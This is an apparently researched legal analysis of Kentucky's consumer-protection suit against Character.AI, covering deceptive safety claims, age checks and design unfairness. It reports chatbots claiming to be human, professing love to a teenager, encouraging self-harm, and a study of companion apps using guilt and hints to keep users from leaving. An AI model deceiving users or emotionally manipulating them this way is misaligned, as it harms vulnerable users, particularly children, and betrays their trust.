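The court also ruled that the state needs to prove its case only by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its account must be more likely true than not. The college had asked for "clear and convincing" proof, the standard for fraud.

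### What must a private buyer prove that the state need not?

Kentucky Revised Statutes (KRS) 367.220 (*Action for recovery of money or property; when action may be brought*, 2025) allows private suits only by people who buy or lease goods or services mainly for personal, family or household use. They must also have suffered an "ascertainable loss of money or property" as a result of the unlawful practice.

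Those conditions would exclude many of the people in Coleman's complaint. A child on the free tier has bought nothing in the ordinary sense. Distress and self-harm are not losses of money or property, although a parent might point to subscription fees or perhaps medical bills. The Kentucky Supreme Court read "purchase" broadly in the Camaro case, holding that Piles and Warner qualified without a completed sale or even a binding contract, but they had handed over a car. It is an open question whether handing over personal data would also count.

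The attorney general sues under a different section, KRS 367.190 (*Injunction*, Kentucky Revised Statutes, 2025). In *Commonwealth Ex Rel. Stephens v. North American Van Lines, Inc* (Kentucky Court of Appeals, 1979), the state had accused a haulage company of using deceptive statements to recruit truck drivers who would buy their own vehicles. The company argued that the drivers were not consumers because they were in business, and the trial court dismissed the case.

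The appeals court revived it, holding that the section sets no express limits on the kinds of activity the attorney general can pursue beyond the "reason to believe" and public interest conditions. The court also refused to apply the household-purchase rule from private suits. Coleman can therefore sue on behalf of children who never paid for Character.AI.

The Attorney General also does not have to show that Kentuckians will suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, or that money would be an inadequate remedy. Courts usually require both before ordering a private defendant to change its conduct. The same section limits where he can sue. He can use Franklin Circuit Court if the practice occurred in Franklin County or if the parties consent, so the Commonwealth may need evidence that the company offered or advertised the service to people in or around Frankfort.

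A win for Coleman could help families and subscribers who bring their own suits. Under KRS 367.220, a permanent injunction or judgment in the attorney general's case is prima facie evidence in a private suit that the defendant used an unlawful practice, which means the court would accept the point unless the company rebutted it. Private plaintiffs can sue until one year after the state's case ends or two years after the violation, whichever is later. They would still have to prove a purchase and a loss.

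## Did Character.AI deceive parents and users about safety?

Kentucky alleges that the defendants presented Character.AI as "safe, age-appropriate, and responsibly moderated" while knowing that it had harmful conversations with minors. None of the company statements in the complaint makes quite that claim. Most describe goals, and a few come closer to promises. The deception claim is therefore stronger where the company gave a specific assurance or kept quiet about a known weakness than where its executives talked about what they hoped to build.

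### What the company said

The Kentucky Attorney General relies mainly on these statements:

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Noam Shazeer, on a podcast | The service would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed" | Prediction, close to puffery |
| Early 2024 | Safety Center on the company's website | The company takes safety "seriously" and treats its safety policies as a "north star" | Aim |
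| Early 2024 | Safety Center | The product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others" | Promise of fact or aim, depending on the reading |
| Early 2024 | Safety Center | A list of banned content, including pornography, impersonation and anything that glorifies self-harm | Closest to a promise of fact |
| July 2025 | Karandeep Anand, chief executive | Work to keep the platform safe, especially for young users, continues | Aim |
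| August 2025 | Anand | The goal was "a safe environment for all", and staff would moderate the community feed | Aim, with a factual claim about the feed |
| October 2025 | Anand | "We need to keep building the safest AI platform on the planet" | Aim and puffery |

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no sensible buyer treats it as fact, such as "the best coffee in the world". Courts generally don't count it as deception. None of the Kentucky decisions discussed above sets a test for puffery, so Judge Shepherd would probably ask whether anyone could prove the statement true or false.

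Anand's statements give Kentucky little support under that approach. Nobody can measure "safest on the planet", and "we need to keep building" implies that work remains. Kentucky gives no source for that quotation. It presents the July statement without quotation marks and cites a CNN article, so the statement may be a journalist's summary. In August, Anand was describing a new social feed to the magazine *Fast Company*. Someone could check whether staff moderated the feed, but the alleged harm happened in private chats.

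Shazeer's remark also sounds like puffery, but it predicts a health benefit for vulnerable people. If a pill maker made the same claim, a regulator would ask for evidence. In the same interview, he called the technology "an experimental science" and said the fun part was letting people use it however they wanted. The company could argue that listeners heard this caveat, while Kentucky could argue that it shows he had no basis for the prediction. Either way, he was speaking four months before the phone app came out, and few parents are likely to have heard him.

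The list of banned content is more concrete. Kentucky says the company "promised that it would not allow" the listed material, but that is Kentucky's wording. Some entries, such as the one on buying and selling illegal drugs, read like rules for users, and a rule doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. This defence is limited because the company's own model writes the characters' half of every chat. The ban on "impersonation of any kind" is also hard to reconcile with a service full of celebrity characters. That entry may be the easiest to prove false, though parents probably cared more about others.

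### Was the "should never" statement deceptive?

The statement that the product "should never" produce harmful responses matters most, because it describes the chats themselves and parents could find it on the company's website. Kentucky dates the statement to January 2024, although the archived copy it cites is from 24 February. A judge using the federal deception test would first ask whether the statement was likely to mislead.

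Kentucky's best argument is that readers would take Character.AI's "should never" statement as an assurance about how the product behaves. If a manufacturer says that a heater "should never" overheat, buyers assume that the manufacturer built and tested it to prevent that. The pro-anorexia bot and the unsealed chats suggest that Character.AI was not so reliable. The company's best argument is that "should" sets a standard, as in "drivers should never text at the wheel". The surrounding sentences describe how the company will design its policies. On this reading, the statement was true as long as the company sincerely held itself to the standard.

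Even then, Kentucky can argue that a company that announces a safety standard implies a serious effort to meet it. Shazeer told an interviewer in April 2023 that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". Kentucky can also cite the Camaro decision, which cast doubt on exempting sellers' predictions.

Timing is a bigger problem for Kentucky, because most of its public evidence of harmful chats comes from after early 2024. The state would need records showing what Character.AI knew when it published the sentence, or proof that the company left the sentence up after receiving reports of harm.

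The judge would then consider how a reasonable consumer would understand the sentence. Kentucky would describe a parent who visits a page called "Safety Center" to decide whether to let a 13-year-old use the app. That parent has no practical way to test a model that gives different answers each time. Many parents knew little about the technology. Sewell Setzer's parents had never heard of large language models, according to his mother's lawsuit. The company would respond that no reasonable adult takes "never" literally, especially when every chat carries a notice that the characters' words are made up. Kentucky has the better argument, because a notice that a conversation is fictional gives no information about whether it is safe.

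Finally, Kentucky must show that the statement was material, which should be easy because the statement is about safety. Character.AI could object that hardly anyone reads a Safety Center and that Kentucky has not identified any Kentuckian who did. But the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was actually deceived, so this objection would matter more to penalties, if the court counted violations by the number of people who saw the statement.

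Kentucky's claim based on this statement would probably survive a motion to dismiss. Kentucky could win or lose at trial, depending on how the judge or jury read "should" and what the company's files showed about early 2024.

### What did the company leave out?

The Kentucky Attorney General lists eight facts that the company allegedly never disclosed after its 2022 launch. Six are about the chatbots' behavior, such as claiming to be real, having sexual conversations and encouraging self-harm. The other two are that the service had no effective age verification and that its parental controls were largely ineffective. Kentucky also alleges that the defendants released the service without "a single affirmative warning, consent prompt, or safety label" about harmful content.

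"Never" is probably too strong. When the company announced its October 2024 safety measures, it said that the changes to minors' models would reduce the likelihood of sensitive or suggestive content, which implies that some would remain. An attentive parent could have inferred from this that the product carried risks, but only after finding the company's blog post. The post also doesn't help defend the company's conduct in the two years before it.

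A seller doesn't have to mention every conceivable danger, but an omission is more serious when the seller has already raised the subject, as the career college did by advertising an employment rate without explaining it. Character Technologies had a safety page. Once it told parents that safety guided its product development, it arguably had to tell them about major gaps in its safeguards.

The best example is age checking. Kentucky alleges that until late 2025, the service accepted whatever birth date a user typed in. The company must have known how its own sign-up page worked, so Kentucky wouldn't need internal emails to prove it knew this. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would also miss any protection reserved for minors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company had probably misclassified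 significant amounts of minors' data as adult data.

Character.AI can answer that anyone signing up could see the service asked only for a birth date, as many other apps do. It may also dispute how easy the check was to evade. Kentucky alleges that a child could open a new account with a false birthday, but techyes.pages.dev's *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reports that the service already stopped users from changing their age or opening a new account with a different age. Both claims could be true if the block recognised only the old email address.

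The claim that the defendants omitted information about harmful chats depends more on internal evidence. Shazeer said in 2023 that large companies worried about launching products that "can say anything", so he understood the general risk, but this does not show that he knew the chatbots were encouraging children to hurt themselves. Kentucky alleges that the defendants had data on those dangers that outsiders could not see. If the company's files confirm this, its silence would be much harder to excuse.

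### Chatbots that said they were human

Kentucky alleges that the service's design "intentionally deceives users into believing" that a chatbot is a real person. The Attorney General reproduces August 2024 App Store reviews from Megan Garcia's lawsuit and cites Common Sense Media's warning on the same point. The reviews can show that some users were confused, but not how many.

Character.AI put a disclaimer on every chat. The old one said that "everything characters say is made up", and in December 2024 the company was replacing it with more detailed wording, according to *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. The company can argue that the disclaimer was about as clear as one can be, and that a character who claims to be human is playing a part, like an actor.

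Character.AI also had a help page for users who suspected that a real person was typing. It explained that characters are "good at pretending to be real". Kentucky quotes this line as marketing, but it works better as evidence for both sides. The company was telling users the truth, but the page also shows that it knew some of them were confused.

Under the FTC's general approach, a disclaimer can clarify a claim but usually can't make up for a false one. Suppose a girl has read the disclaimer but still sincerely asks a character whether it is real. If the bot replies that it is a person, it contradicts the disclaimer just when she is unsure what to believe. The disclaimer therefore probably protects the company when a pirate character claims to be a human pirate, but much less when a user has stepped out of the story to ask. Kentucky would need transcripts of such exchanges.

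Character.AI's marketing may have made the confusion worse. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the company marketed the service as "AI that feels alive". The slogan includes the word "AI", but it encourages the impression the disclaimer is supposed to correct.

How well a disclaimer works also depends on who the "reasonable consumer" is. Kentucky's complaint uses the phrase without saying whether it means a child, a parent or an adult user. Under the FTC's approach, that depends partly on whom the company targeted. Kentucky points to the characters from children's programmes as evidence that it targeted children. The company can respond that minors registered only about a tenth of its US accounts, though that share leaves out children who gave a false age.

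A judge who took a teenager's viewpoint would be more likely to find the bots' claims misleading. The American Psychological Association warned in June 2025 that adolescents are less likely than adults to question what a bot tells them, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from real understanding. But the same viewpoint would weaken Kentucky's case on the safety statements, because few 13-year-olds read a Safety Center or follow interviews with chief executives. Kentucky would do better to argue that parents are the audience for the safety statements and children for what the bots said. The KCPA's ban doesn't seem to require the same viewpoint for both.

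### How the safeguards changed

On 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued, Character.AI announced the suicide-prevention pop-up and the changes to minors' models. It also announced better detection of content that broke its rules, a revised disclaimer, and a notification for users after an hour on the service. Keywords related to suicide or self-harm triggered the pop-up, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, so a child who only hinted at suicide might not have seen it. Kentucky says the measures were below industry standard, but doesn't say what that standard was.

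Kentucky may also have missed a point in its own favour. It describes the hourly notification and the new disclaimer as October changes, but *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* reported about seven weeks later that the company was still "in the process" of adding them. Unless the October announcement made clear that these features were still to come, it gave parents a false impression of the product.

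The company was also slow to remove characters that outsiders had reported. After Character.AI made its promises in late 2024, Futurism rechecked characters it had flagged and found many still live. One, "Your Uncle", was publicly described as a sexual predator, and users had logged more than 80,000 conversations with it. This is stronger evidence than a harmful reply that got past a filter, because the company had received a specific warning and anyone could read the description.

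In December 2024, Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers that it had developed over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). It also limited minors to reviewed characters and stopped them from creating public ones. Minors could no longer edit the bots' replies, which had let them add material that the filters might have blocked.

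The company said only that the new model would reduce the likelihood of sensitive or suggestive replies. Some headlines were more definite, including that of Schwartz's article, *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. A parent who saw only that headline would have taken it as a guarantee, though a court is unlikely to blame the company for a headline it didn't write.

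Kentucky argues that the December changes failed, citing harmful chats and complaints that continued in 2025. It also cites a January 2025 email from a reporter about a marketing message the company had sent her, but the January complaint redacts its contents. The unsealed chats don't show which safeguard failed. If the users had registered as minors, the new model or the review of characters didn't work. If they had claimed to be adults, those protections never applied and the age check failed.

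The company also kept characters that called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors, but added a stronger disclaimer against relying on them for professional advice. Nearly two years later, the attorneys general were still asking that any buyer of the company remove characters posing as therapists, doctors or attorneys.

Character.AI introduced Parental Insights in March 2025. It gave parents a weekly report of how long their child spent on the service and which characters the child talked to most, but didn't show the conversations, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Kentucky objects that a parent couldn't see whether a chat was dangerous, and that a child could stop the reports by changing the email address on the account. The feature also depended on the child's cooperation. In September 2026, ConductAtlas,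 which tracks companies' published policies, captured instructions telling parents to look for an invitation from their teenager.

These weaknesses don't make the feature deceptive. The company called it a "first step" and was open about leaving out the chats, which teenagers might reasonably want to keep private. The company would have misled parents only if it had suggested that children couldn't avoid the reports.

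The largest change came in late 2025. On 29 October, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce a new age-assurance system (Fortune, 2025). According to Futurism, the system included an in-house tool that analysed users' chats and connected accounts. Minors could still make videos and use Stories, a feature in which they set up a scenario between characters.

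Kentucky alleges that Stories showed minors explicit relationships and violence, and that a false birth date still gave users access to the ordinary chats, as it did for the *60 Minutes* researchers. But an age check that analyses people's chats has few to analyse on a new account, so the researchers' test doesn't show whether it would have caught them later. Anand conceded that somebody could always get round any age check and said the goal was better accuracy, not perfection, as techyes.pages.dev reports. His concession makes it harder to argue that the company oversold the new system.

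Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI called its restrictions more conservative than its peers'. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, a critic said age limits should have been part of the original release. Both may be right, since being stricter than competitors in 2025 doesn't excuse three years of weak age checks.

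Giella reports that in 2026 the company announced more support for users who expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way for users to block each other. That October, Oberoi tried and failed to reproduce the harmful chats, which is mildly encouraging. A few days later, the attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the limits on minors could still be avoided, didn't cover Stories and could disappear under a new owner.

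The Safety Center's wording has also changed. It now states a "goal" of creating a safe service, and ConductAtlas observes that it sets no specific safety standards that users could rely on. This is much harder to attack as a false promise than "should never", but parents also learn less from it about what the product will do.

### Do the later fixes show good faith or earlier knowledge?

The timing suggests outside pressure drove many of the changes. The first set came the day Garcia sued, and the second came three days after two more families sued in Texas. The end of open-ended chat followed three new lawsuits in September 2025. It also came 13 days after the Australian regulator demanded details of the company's child-safety measures, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

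But a company can respond to a lawsuit and still be trying to protect its users. The month of work on the teen model must have begun before the Texas suit. Anand denied that specific safety concerns had led to the 2025 restriction and pointed to open questions about the long-term effects of chatbots. With that explanation, the company avoids admitting that the chats were unsafe, but it has a harder time presenting the restriction as a prompt response to users' complaints.

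Kentucky may be limited in how it can use the fixes as evidence. Its rules of evidence, like the federal ones, generally bar a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove that the defendant was at fault before taking it, because companies would otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. A plaintiff can still use the precaution for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

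The rule gives the company less protection for what it did after each fix. By October 2024 it knew that some users were discussing suicide with its characters, because it had built a pop-up for those users. If it then failed to warn parents in 2025, Kentucky could cite the pop-up as evidence of what the company knew by then. For the period before October 2024, Kentucky would have to rely on internal records and on what the founders had learned at Google.

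The fixes could also affect penalties. Like the career college after it revised its web page, Character Technologies could argue that any violation after November 2025 wasn't willful, because by then it had ended open-ended chat for declared minors and admitted that age checks were imperfect. It would have more trouble arguing this about the preceding 13 months, when it knew about the dangers, kept receiving complaints and still let minors chat freely with its characters.

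## Was the product's design an unfair practice?

The Commonwealth also argues that the product's design was unfair, regardless of what the company said about it. It alleges that Character Technologies built chatbots that manipulated children into trusting them and staying on the service, and that the company put growth ahead of children's safety. This claim is strongest against the company's decisions to take users' word for their age and to let conversations continue after a filter had found something dangerous. It is weaker against human-like conversation in general, which many users wanted from the service.

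### The features Kentucky objects to

Kentucky's broadest objection is that the chatbots act like people. The state's Attorney General alleges that the company "intentionally modeled" their conversations to "simulate friendship, empathy, and trust". In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers at the corporate law firm O'Melveny describe human-like design as a leading concern about chatbots among state attorneys general.

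Character Technologies clearly wanted its characters to seem human. Shazeer explained why in *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, a 2023 episode of the podcast No Priors. He said that assistants such as Siri have to avoid offending anyone, so they end up boring, and that people want something that "feels human".

A bot can sound human without using claimed feelings to influence someone. The bot that professed love for Juliana Peralta and the one that urged Sewell Setzer to engage only with it are better examples of manipulation than a chatty sea captain character. But the public evidence doesn't show what caused that behaviour. The company may have trained its model to deepen attachment, a user may have written a possessive character, or the model may have continued a romantic story in the usual way. The company's training instructions and test results could help establish the cause.

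The characters from children's programmes may show whom the company wanted to attract. Kentucky names *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and says that in 2025 Disney demanded the removal of its characters. It also alleges that the company created new characters to follow demand and market trends, including for holiday campaigns. Kentucky doesn't say whether the company or its users made the children's characters. If users made them, they are weaker evidence that the company targeted children, although the company still hosted them and generated their replies.

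Until late 2025, almost every protection for minors depended on the birth date a child typed in. Kentucky calls the filters "reactive rather than preventive". In tests by journalists and researchers, the conversation often stayed open after a warning or a blocked message. A service can instead check a reply before displaying it, or stop the role-play once a user mentions suicide.

The evidence on voice calls is thinner. Common Sense Media found the guardrails particularly weak in voice mode, but Kentucky doesn't describe any voice conversation with a child or explain why the filters worked less well there.

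Kentucky also has little public evidence about prompts to return. Apart from the redacted marketing email, the January complaint quotes an Australian news article that described young users as "extremely addicted", which can't establish addiction. The most useful figure comes from Shazeer, who told No Priors in April 2023 that people who sent a message on a given day were active for about two hours on average. That figure excludes people who didn't send a message that day, so it describes the service's keener users. It still shows that the company was measuring heavy use and regarded it as a success, since Shazeer called it "a great metric" that people were finding value in the service.

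### Does this kind of design change behaviour?

The American Psychological Association's June 2025 advisory supports the claim that teenagers are more vulnerable than adults. In the passage Kentucky quotes, the association warned that adolescents may not notice the "persuasive intent" behind a system's advice and are likely to be especially susceptible to characters that present themselves as friends or mentors. The advisory is expert guidance about AI in general, and the quoted passage does not measure how much a companion chatbot changes a teenager's behaviour.

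The best experimental evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). Its first author, Julian De Freitas, is a Harvard Business School researcher, not the defendant Daniel De Freitas. The researchers studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye, because a company then has the most to gain from keeping the user on the service.

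The researchers first tested six apps, including Character.AI. An AI model played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two people independently judged whether each was emotionally manipulative. Manipulative tactics included making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something the user would miss, and ignoring the goodbye.

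On Character.AI, 53 of the 200 replies (26.5%) were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced none. The headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all six apps was about 31%.

Character.AI was therefore worse than two of the other apps and better than three. The researchers chose popular characters at random, so the result suggests that users could easily encounter this behaviour. It doesn't show that the company intended the behaviour. The audit also didn't test what children see, and its simulated conversations were much shorter than many real ones.

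A second study tested whether such replies work. The researchers analysed results from 1,161 adults (average age 42) who chatted for 15 minutes with a bot built for the study using OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies, assigned at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did on average after the reply.

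| Bot's reply to the goodbye | Further time | Further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complaint that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Plea that it needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

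All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led people to write more in response to all five. Enjoyment and guilt didn't explain the results. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's wording can keep adults talking after they have decided to stop. The effect was small in absolute terms, at most about 80 extra seconds on average, and the study covered one session with a different chatbot. It does not show that Character.AI caused a child to become dependent or isolated. A teenager who talks to the same character every night might respond more strongly to the pleas or learn to ignore them.

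Manipulative goodbyes also may not be good business. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using an app and to criticise it to others. A company could still use them if it prioritised daily minutes of use over long-term loyalty, but Kentucky would need internal evidence that Character Technologies had those priorities.

The Kentucky Attorney General doesn't cite this research in the January complaint and relies more on surveys. In one, 38% of students agreed that talking to AI was easier than talking to their parents. In another, more than a third of teenagers had chosen AI companions over people for serious conversations. These figures show that many young people confide in AI, but they cover AI products in general and don't establish that manipulation is the reason.

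### What did the founders know?

Kentucky argues that Google refused to release Meena and LaMDA because they were unsafe, that Shazeer and De Freitas knew this, and that they therefore knew Character.AI would endanger children. The evidence for the first two claims is reasonable, but the third is mostly inference.

Kentucky accurately quotes Shazeer's remark about products that "can say anything", his answer to an interviewer who asked why Google hadn't released LaMDA. He guessed that Google had weighed the risk against what it could gain, and said a start-up could "move faster". He didn't mention children, self-harm or manipulation.

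The complaint's next quotation is less faithful to its context. The complaint reports that Shazeer "continued" by saying that he wanted to build the product and "launch as fast as we can". In the No Priors transcript, he was answering a new question, about how Character.AI began. The words are genuine, but he was recalling how he and De Freitas had noticed other people finding investors and starting companies, not describing a plan to escape Google's safety rules.

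The same transcript helps settle the complaint's inconsistent founding dates. Shazeer said he and De Freitas "had left before" Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient. This fits the 2021 date and contradicts the allegation that they left afterwards.

Shazeer also described LaMDA as a renamed version of Meena. The Kentucky Attorney General presents Google's treatment of the two models as separate warnings, but it may have been one decision about a developing project. The complaint cites no source for its claim that Google thought Meena "too dangerous". It also puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks and says, again without a source, that Shazeer publicly acknowledged this, but his answer to No Priors was much milder.

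A February 2022 research paper that both founders co-wrote on LaMDA may be more useful. Kentucky alleges that they launched Character.AI seven months later without finishing the work needed to meet the paper's "minimal safety objectives". Kentucky doesn't list those objectives or say what remained unfinished. Bloomberg Government notes that the company has said it built its own models "from the ground up". Kentucky therefore can't assume that Character.AI shared all of LaMDA's weaknesses, and would have to compare the safety work on the two systems.

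Kentucky overlooks what may be the most damaging part of the No Priors interview. Shazeer said that many people used Character.AI because they were "lonely or troubled" and had nobody else to talk to. He gave the example of a user who had made a video game character their therapist, and called using the service for emotional support "just terrific". So he knew, seven months before Peralta died, that vulnerable people relied on the characters, although nothing he said shows that he knew they were being hurt. Elad Gil, an interviewer who had invested in the company, didn't press him on safety.

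Shazeer gave another interview, *universally accessible intelligence*, to Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invested in Character Technologies. He explained that the company had started with companionship because a medical chatbot would take longer. Its makers would have to be very careful about false information, he said, "but friends you can do really fast". Kentucky could argue that he treated friendship as a low-risk use while knowing that lonely people would depend on it. The company could answer that he was comparing the need for factual accuracy, and that a fictional friend doesn't need to be as accurate as a doctor.

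These interviews support the claim that the founders put speed first, but they provide less evidence about profit. When asked on No Priors about making money, Shazeer joked that the company would lose money on every user and "make it up in volume". a16z was more direct in a post about its investment, predicting that companies would prosper by feeding user engagement back into their models. This prediction shows that engagement was commercially valuable, but it isn't evidence that managers rejected a safety measure to increase it. Kentucky also uses the term "blitzscaling", which means growing quickly at the expense of efficiency, but its source is a general business book.

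Stronger evidence would be a record showing that managers learned of a specific danger, considered a remedy and postponed it because it would reduce use. The company's files may contain such a record. Kentucky alleges that the company tracked use by age group, including declared minors and children under 13. If it did, managers could at least have known that children were using the service.

### Would the design fail the federal unfairness test?

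Under the federal test, the Commonwealth would have to prove a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that wasn't outweighed by benefits. It doesn't need to prove the founders had bad motives, although what they knew is relevant to penalties and to whether the conduct was unconscionable.

Encouraging a child to cut or starve themselves creates an obvious risk of serious injury. Coleman has said that thousands of Kentucky users are under 18, so even a low rate of dangerous replies could affect a substantial number of children. If 3,000 children used the service and one in a hundred received such a reply in a year, 30 would be affected. Kentucky needs the actual rate, or at least enough examples from Kentucky accounts to show that the risk wasn't remote.

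An unfairness claim based on attachment alone would be harder to prove. An extra minute of conversation is not a substantial injury, and the FTC doesn't ordinarily treat emotional impact by itself as one. Kentucky's claim would be stronger if the state showed that attachment led to something more serious, such as lost sleep, withdrawal from school or a failure to seek help.

#### Could children or parents have avoided the harm?

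The company can argue that nobody had to use Character.AI. Every chat carried a disclaimer, a user could close the app at any time, and parents could remove it from a child's phone. Children who lied about their age also bypassed protections the company had provided for them.

These points are persuasive for an informed adult, but much less so for a 13-year-old who trusts a character and can't predict when it will switch from comforting them to encouraging self-harm. A warning that appears after a harmful reply comes too late for the user to avoid it. The company also chose an age check that any child could defeat with a false birth date, and it could easily foresee that some would.

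Parents had better judgement than their children but less information, because they couldn't see the chats. Before March 2025, the company didn't even send them reports of which characters their children used. A parent might reasonably have thought that an app full of cartoon and video game characters was harmless.

The company's argument is stronger for the period after the first wrongful death suit in October 2024, because news coverage gave parents more reason to worry and the company added stronger disclaimers. But some parents would have missed the news, and others wouldn't have known that their child had an account. The Commonwealth's case on this element is therefore strongest for the period from the 2022 launch to late 2024, although its most direct evidence of harmful chats dates from 2025.

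#### What benefits weigh against the harm?

Character.AI gave people entertainment, writing practice and company. De Freitas and colleagues criticize manipulative goodbyes, but they also cite earlier research in which AI companions reduced loneliness. A teenager with nobody to confide in might benefit from talking to a chatbot, and a court shouldn't assume that all time spent on the service was wasted or harmful.

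Much depends on how the judge defines the practice. If Kentucky challenges human-like chatbots as a whole, the court has to weigh all of those benefits. If it challenges the decision to continue a role-play after a child mentions suicide, the court has almost no benefits to weigh, because shy teenagers can enjoy a character's company without it encouraging self-harm.

Self-declared ages fall between these cases. They make signing up quick and spare users from handing over an identity document or a photograph of their face. Those are real benefits, especially for adults who want to discuss private matters. But these benefits would better justify weak age checks if the company had applied its strongest protections to everyone whose age it didn't know.

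Heavy use is a poor measure of benefit. In the goodbye experiment, participants who kept talking were often curious or annoyed, and most of those whose conversations the researchers read had said again that they wanted to leave. The two-hour average that pleased Shazeer could reflect people having fun, people getting support and people who found it hard to stop.

### Would better safeguards have been feasible?

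Character.AI's later changes are the most convincing evidence that better safeguards were possible. The company developed a separate model for teenagers in about a month and ended open-ended chat for declared minors within four weeks of announcing the change. It also removed Disney's characters after the studio complained, which shows that it could act against a whole group of characters. The Commonwealth could probably use these measures as evidence if the company argued that better safeguards weren't feasible.

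"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications," a 2022 paper that Character.AI's founders co-wrote, describes generating several possible replies and using a trained classifier to discard unsafe ones before the user sees any. The founders therefore knew of a preventive filter before they launched Character.AI, although the paper presents it as a promising method rather than a complete solution.

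Manipulative goodbyes may have been easier to reduce. The companion app Flourish gave none in 200 tests, which shows that such an app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish has a single companion built for wellness, and controlling Character.AI's millions of fictional characters with different personalities is harder.

Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its model's rules in December 2025. By then, California had passed a law requiring companion chatbot providers to disclose that users are talking to AI and to adopt protocols that reduce the risk of suicide. These steps help show what was practical in 2025, but they are weaker evidence about 2022, when few companies had released a product like this.

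No safeguard would have stopped every harmful reply. The ChatGPT tests of October 2026 showed that persistent users could still get past the protections of a much larger company. Strict filters could also interrupt harmless fiction, or abruptly cut off a distressed child who might then not seek help from anyone else.

Kentucky could point to simple measures, such as treating users of unknown age as minors, ending sexual role-play with declared minors and offering help before continuing a conversation about suicide. It doesn't have to show that a perfect filter existed. Character Technologies would have to explain why even the simple measures were impractical in 2023 and 2024. They would have lost the company some users and interrupted more conversations, but it is hard to argue that these drawbacks outweigh a risk to children's lives.

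### Was the design unconscionable?

If Judge Shepherd reads "unconscionable" as requiring something worse than ordinary unfairness, Kentucky will need to prove exploitation. The state alleges in paragraph 134 that the defendants deliberately targeted minors and took advantage of their psychological vulnerabilities. The company had a clear advantage over a child user because it could measure use and adjust the model, while the child saw only a friendly character.

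An imbalance of knowledge isn't enough by itself, since nearly every software company knows more than its customers. The Commonwealth's case would be stronger if it proved the company learned that characters were encouraging declared minors to hurt themselves and still left those characters available. That would come close to the ordinary meaning of oppression. The user complaints of 2025 offer some support for this, but the public evidence doesn't show what managers did after receiving them, beyond the automated reply.

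The company would answer that "unconscionable" comes from contract law and doesn't suit a free service that users can leave whenever they like. But the KCPA bans unfair "acts or practices", not only harsh contract terms, and a child who believes that a character loves them may not feel free to leave. The company could also cite its repeated safety changes as evidence that it wasn't indifferent. That argument is stronger, particularly after the company ended open-ended chat for declared minors.

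A court would probably find human-like speech alone too ordinary to be unconscionable, because novels, games and films also encourage people to care about invented characters. A character telling a particular child that it loves them is more troubling because it responds to what that child tells it, but Kentucky would still need to connect this behaviour to the company's choices. Continuing to provide dangerous conversations to users the company knew were minors would be the easiest practice to call unconscionable, if Kentucky can prove it from the company's records.

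### Is this product liability under another name?

The Commonwealth repeatedly describes Character.AI as "defective". In paragraph 9 of its complaint, it calls the service "a defective and unreasonably dangerous product", which is standard language from product liability law, the law on compensation for injuries caused by unsafe products. It also refers to the "stream of commerce" and to what "prudent designers" would have foreseen. However, none of its five counts is a product liability claim.

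The defendants could argue that Coleman is trying to avoid the limits of product liability law. Someone who sues over a product's design in Kentucky usually has to prove that the design caused an injury and that a safer one was feasible. Under Kentucky's Product Liability Act, courts also presume that a design wasn't defective if it met the prevailing standards of its time, which could help a company that launched one of the first services of its kind. If every unsafe design were also an "unfair practice", the attorney general could seek penalties for thousands of products without meeting those requirements.

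Paragraph 97 gives this objection some support. In it, the Kentucky Attorney General argues that the service's design broke the KCPA partly because it violated "established principles of product design", but the KCPA doesn't mention such principles. The Kentucky Court of Appeals has refused to add words to the Act to deal with new technology, and the Kentucky Supreme Court has held that incompetently carrying out a contract doesn't by itself violate the Act. A judge could reason that a poorly made filter is likewise a matter for other areas of law.

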